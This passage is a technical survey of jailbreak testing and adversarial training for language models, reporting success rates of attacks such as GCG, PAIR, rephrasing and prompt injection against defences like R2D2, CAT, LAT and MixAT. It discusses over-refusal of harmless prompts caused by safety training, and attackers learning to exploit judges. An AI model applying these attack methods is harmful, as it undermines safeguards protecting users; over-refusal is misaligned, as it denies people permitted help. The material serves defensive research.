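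Anyone can check a "found" answer, because the oracle supplies the response, one run of the model gives its probability, and the judge or a person can read the response. A "not found" answer comes with no such evidence. It rules out a jailbreak only if the search covered every response above the threshold. Otherwise, it shows only that there was no jailbreak among the responses searched. Exact solvers for ReLU networks have the same asymmetry.

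Lin and colleagues built a search program, Boa, and ran it on eight open models with 128 harmful prompts. Boa first samples ten ordinary responses, then uses the judge's scores to guide a search through less likely ones, for up to ten minutes per prompt. Their percentages for two of the models correspond to these numbers of prompts:

| Model | Harmful response found | Search ran out of time | Search finished and found nothing |
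|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 31 | 89 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 17 | 53 | 58 |

For the smaller model, Boa gave a definite answer on only 39 of the 128 prompts. It still found harmful responses for 24.2% of prompts, about twice the 11.7% that repeated random sampling found after processing the same number of tokens.

The answers also depend heavily on the settings. For the smaller Llama model, the share of prompts with a harmful response rose from 12.5% to 31.3% when Lin and colleagues lowered $\varepsilon$ from 1 to $10^{-8}$. The share exceeded 90% with some other common decoding rules. A certificate for one decoding rule therefore provides little information about safety under another.

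Most jailbreak evaluations check only the model's most likely response. To measure what this misses, Lin and colleagues ran Boa on prompts that existing attacks had produced. On Llama 3.1, the usual test found that 25.0% of the prompts worked, while Boa found harmful responses for 39.1%. With a different attack on Qwen 3, the figures were 13.3% and 46.9%.

### Judges that make mistakes

A judge that misses a harmful response causes a false certificate. If it instead flags a harmless response, the resulting false counterexample makes the attack look more successful than it is. Training on that counterexample teaches the model to avoid an acceptable answer.

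*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges' assessments of harm with people's. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, kept the responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and obtained human labels for 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

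This test is harder than ordinary use because it leaves out the plain refusals that the first judge correctly marked as harmless. The judges would probably do better on a full set of responses. But evaluations usually count an attack as successful once the judge flags a single response, so errors among flagged responses are the ones that distort the results.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from these errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. An attack that samples 10,000 harmless responses would produce about ten false successes on average, and the chance of getting none is less than one in 20,000. One of the five attacks, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags.

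Longer searches did not help much either. As the attacks went on, people did not rate the responses as more harmful, which suggests that some attacks were exploiting quirks of the judge. Combining several judges does not reliably fix this, since on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request before concluding that an attack has worked.

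Judges also miss harmful responses. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that the share of harmful responses a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points when the style of the responses changed. When they deliberately altered the responses to fool the judges, some judges missed every harmful one.

The choice of judge affects the jailbreak oracle too. In development tests on one model, Lin and colleagues found harmful responses for 35% of prompts when the judge was a simple word filter, and for 52.6% to 70% when it was one of various language models. They chose the language model with the highest rate as their default judge. A judge that often flags harmless responses would also give a high rate, so this comparison doesn't show which judge was most accurate.

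### Attackers used in training

During training, the attacker usually works with a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $y_h$ written in advance and a refusal $y_s$. It looks for an altered prompt $\hat x$ that makes $y_h$ as likely as possible. The trainer then lowers

$$\log P_\theta(y_h \mid \hat x) - \log P_\theta(y_s \mid \hat x),$$

which makes the harmful response less likely and the refusal more likely. A further term keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to what they were. Because the attacker aims for one particular response, it can reject a prompt that would have drawn out a different harmful one. Image attacks that maximize cross-entropy can make a similar mistake.

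Training methods differ mainly in where the attacker searches. R2D2 uses GCG to search for real tokens, and training a 7-billion-parameter model this way took more than 100 GPU-hours. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings instead. Embeddings can change by any amount, so the attacker can follow the gradient as PGD does on images, with a small fraction of the compute. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same to the model's activations, the numbers its hidden layers compute. MixAT rephrases the request, then perturbs the embeddings of the new version.

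*MixAT* compares these methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model, using seven attacks. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded, and the last column shows the percentage of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that the model still answered. LAT has two rows because the researchers tried two ways of preserving the model's ordinary behaviour.

| Training | GCG | Rephrasing attack | At least one of seven attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
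|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Rephrasings only | 55.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| CAT | 5.0 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| LAT, first version | 45.0 | 62.5 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| LAT, second version | 20.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |

R2D2 stopped every GCG attack but failed against most rephrased requests. Training on rephrasings stopped nearly all of those but left the model vulnerable to GCG. Both methods also protected against some attacks not used in training. For example, PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises the request, succeeded on 97.5% of requests against the original model, 7.5% after R2D2 and 15.0% after training on rephrasings. Even so, each method left 77.5% of requests open to at least one attack.

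Robustness can also carry over within a single type of attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Fu and colleagues' result that training a model against added strings of length n can protect it against strings of length on the order of n². It also cites a theoretical analysis of why perturbing embeddings helps against real prompts. Neither result implies protection against every kind of prompt.

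Developers can also train a language model to write the attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, and trains defending models against the resulting attackers. The best attacker succeeded on 90% to 91% of requests against GPT-4.1, the model it was trained against. Models whose safety training had been removed were poor attackers, so a willingness to write harmful text is not enough. A learned attacker produces real prompts and needs no gradients from its target. But if an automatic judge assigns the rewards, the attacker can learn to exploit the judge as well as the target.

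### Internal states that no prompt can produce

Every prompt produces a pattern of activations inside the model. Suppose an attacker can choose any pattern from a region that includes all those produced by prompts in $U(x)$. If the model is safe throughout that region, it is also safe on $U(x)$. This is why *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) describes attacks on activations as a relaxation of attacks on inputs. The attacker only has to find an internal state that causes a failure, not a prompt that produces that state.

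The region also contains states that no prompt can produce. For example, in the two-unit network from the section on exact solvers, an attacker who could set the hidden units directly could make both equal to 2. No input can do this if each number may change by at most 1. The network would then fail, although it is robust on every real input. Such false alarms also make interval arithmetic inconclusive.

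When an incomplete verifier raises a false alarm, it only returns "unknown", but a false alarm during training changes the model, which may learn to refuse harmless requests whose internal states look similar.

In practice, latent attacks don't give full coverage either. They usually search near the states produced by the original request, and a rephrased request may produce states well outside that region. The gradient search can also miss failures within the region. Hu and colleagues removed the limit on the size of embedding perturbations and restricted only the number of search steps, so the effective perturbation set depends on how far the search moves in those steps.

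The idea behind latent attacks goes back to Paul Christiano's concern about inputs that developers cannot create during training, such as one containing the factors of RSA-2048. In 2019, Evan Hubinger developed Christiano's proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The adversary only has to describe a situation in which the model would behave unacceptably, without producing an actual input. Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input and set two conditions:

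- The model can still learn fairly easily to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.
- The adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if there is one.

These conditions conflict. Allowing more pseudo-inputs makes the adversary's search easier, but it also gives the model more ways to fail, including some that could never arise. Hubinger's solution is to weight each description $\alpha$ by the chance that a real input will match it. The training penalty is then based on

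$$\max_\alpha \; \Pr[x \text{ matches } \alpha]\cdot \Pr[M \text{ behaves unacceptably on } x \mid x \text{ matches } \alpha],$$

where $x$ is an input that the model receives in use. A situation that cannot occur has a probability of zero, so it adds nothing to the penalty. The difficulty is estimating these probabilities, especially the second, since the trainer may be unable to generate a single matching input to test.

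*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) replaced descriptions with direct changes to a model's activations. This made the idea much easier to implement, because a gradient search can find such changes. But current latent attacks limit only the size of the change or the number of steps, and don't estimate how likely the resulting state is to occur. Their results therefore don't show whether a danger is rare or impossible.

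Training against internal attacks tends to make models refuse more harmless prompts, but unreachable states cannot be the only cause. R2D2, whose attacker searched only real text, answered the fewest harmless prompts in the comparison above. Any training that rewards refusals can lead a model to refuse too often.

### Trained defences against stronger attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for the attacker, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the defences rely on training:

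| Defence | Threat | Result with adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% success |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% success, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors do not explain these results.

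They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, people collectively succeeded in 100% of cases and the automated search in 69%. Human attackers can expose false certificates for language models much as exact solvers do for small image networks, but unlike a solver they can't prove that no attack exists. The comparison was between a large group of people and a single search program, so one person might not have outperformed it.

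*The Attacker Moves Second* argues that the three trained defences failed because they were trained on attacks prepared in advance. In image models, adversarial training has produced real robustness only when the attack adapts to the model as it learns. The tests by Hu and colleagues show that adapting the attack during training is not enough for language models. CAT and LAT both attack the current model at every training step, yet nearly all the harmful requests succeeded when the testers combined five attacks.

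The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, again in percentages. The "generated prompts" attack uses a separate language model to write varied, natural-sounding prompts.

| Training | GCG | Generated prompts | At least one of five attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
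| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

In 2025, *MixAT* reported that fewer than 20% of requests got through its defense, even when the tester combined several attacks. Within a year, a new kind of attack got 77% of requests through a version of the same defense.

A defence can look very different when an attack searches the model's outputs instead of its inputs. Lin and colleagues ran Boa, which searches outputs, on a model trained with LAT. Using 128 unaltered prompts, they found no harmful responses under the model's default decoding rule and only three under a riskier one. LAT may therefore make harmful responses to the original requests very unlikely while leaving the model vulnerable to other wordings.

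Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods concentrated on the worst perturbation near each training prompt and neglected the variety of prompts people might write. Because text has no agreed perturbation set, a failure on a reworded request can count as either an attack the search missed or a gap in the training data. Their method, distributional adversarial training, addresses both. For each harmful request, a generator produces 1,000 prompts, the trainer keeps the 16 most effective, and the attacker then perturbs their embeddings. CAT alone and training on generated prompts alone each left 88% of requests open to at least one attack. Combining them reduced this to 36%, and to 18% on Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

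They also prove a bound on what the generator's errors can cost. If the worst-case loss never exceeds $M$, and the generator's distribution of prompts differs from the real one by at most $\eta$ in total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any event), averaged over harmful responses, then

$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{generated}}| \le 2M\eta,$$

where each $R$ is the average worst-case loss. Nobody knows $\eta$ for real prompts, and adversaries may deliberately choose prompts that the generator rarely produces. The bound also concerns the true worst case near each prompt, which a gradient search may not find.

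The 36% figure may be too low, because the strongest attack in the test generates prompts in the same way as the training method, and the other four attacks were not designed to defeat this defence. It may also be too high, because the evaluation used StrongREJECT as its judge, with the same cut-off score as the first judge in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where people considered only 22% of the flagged responses harmful.
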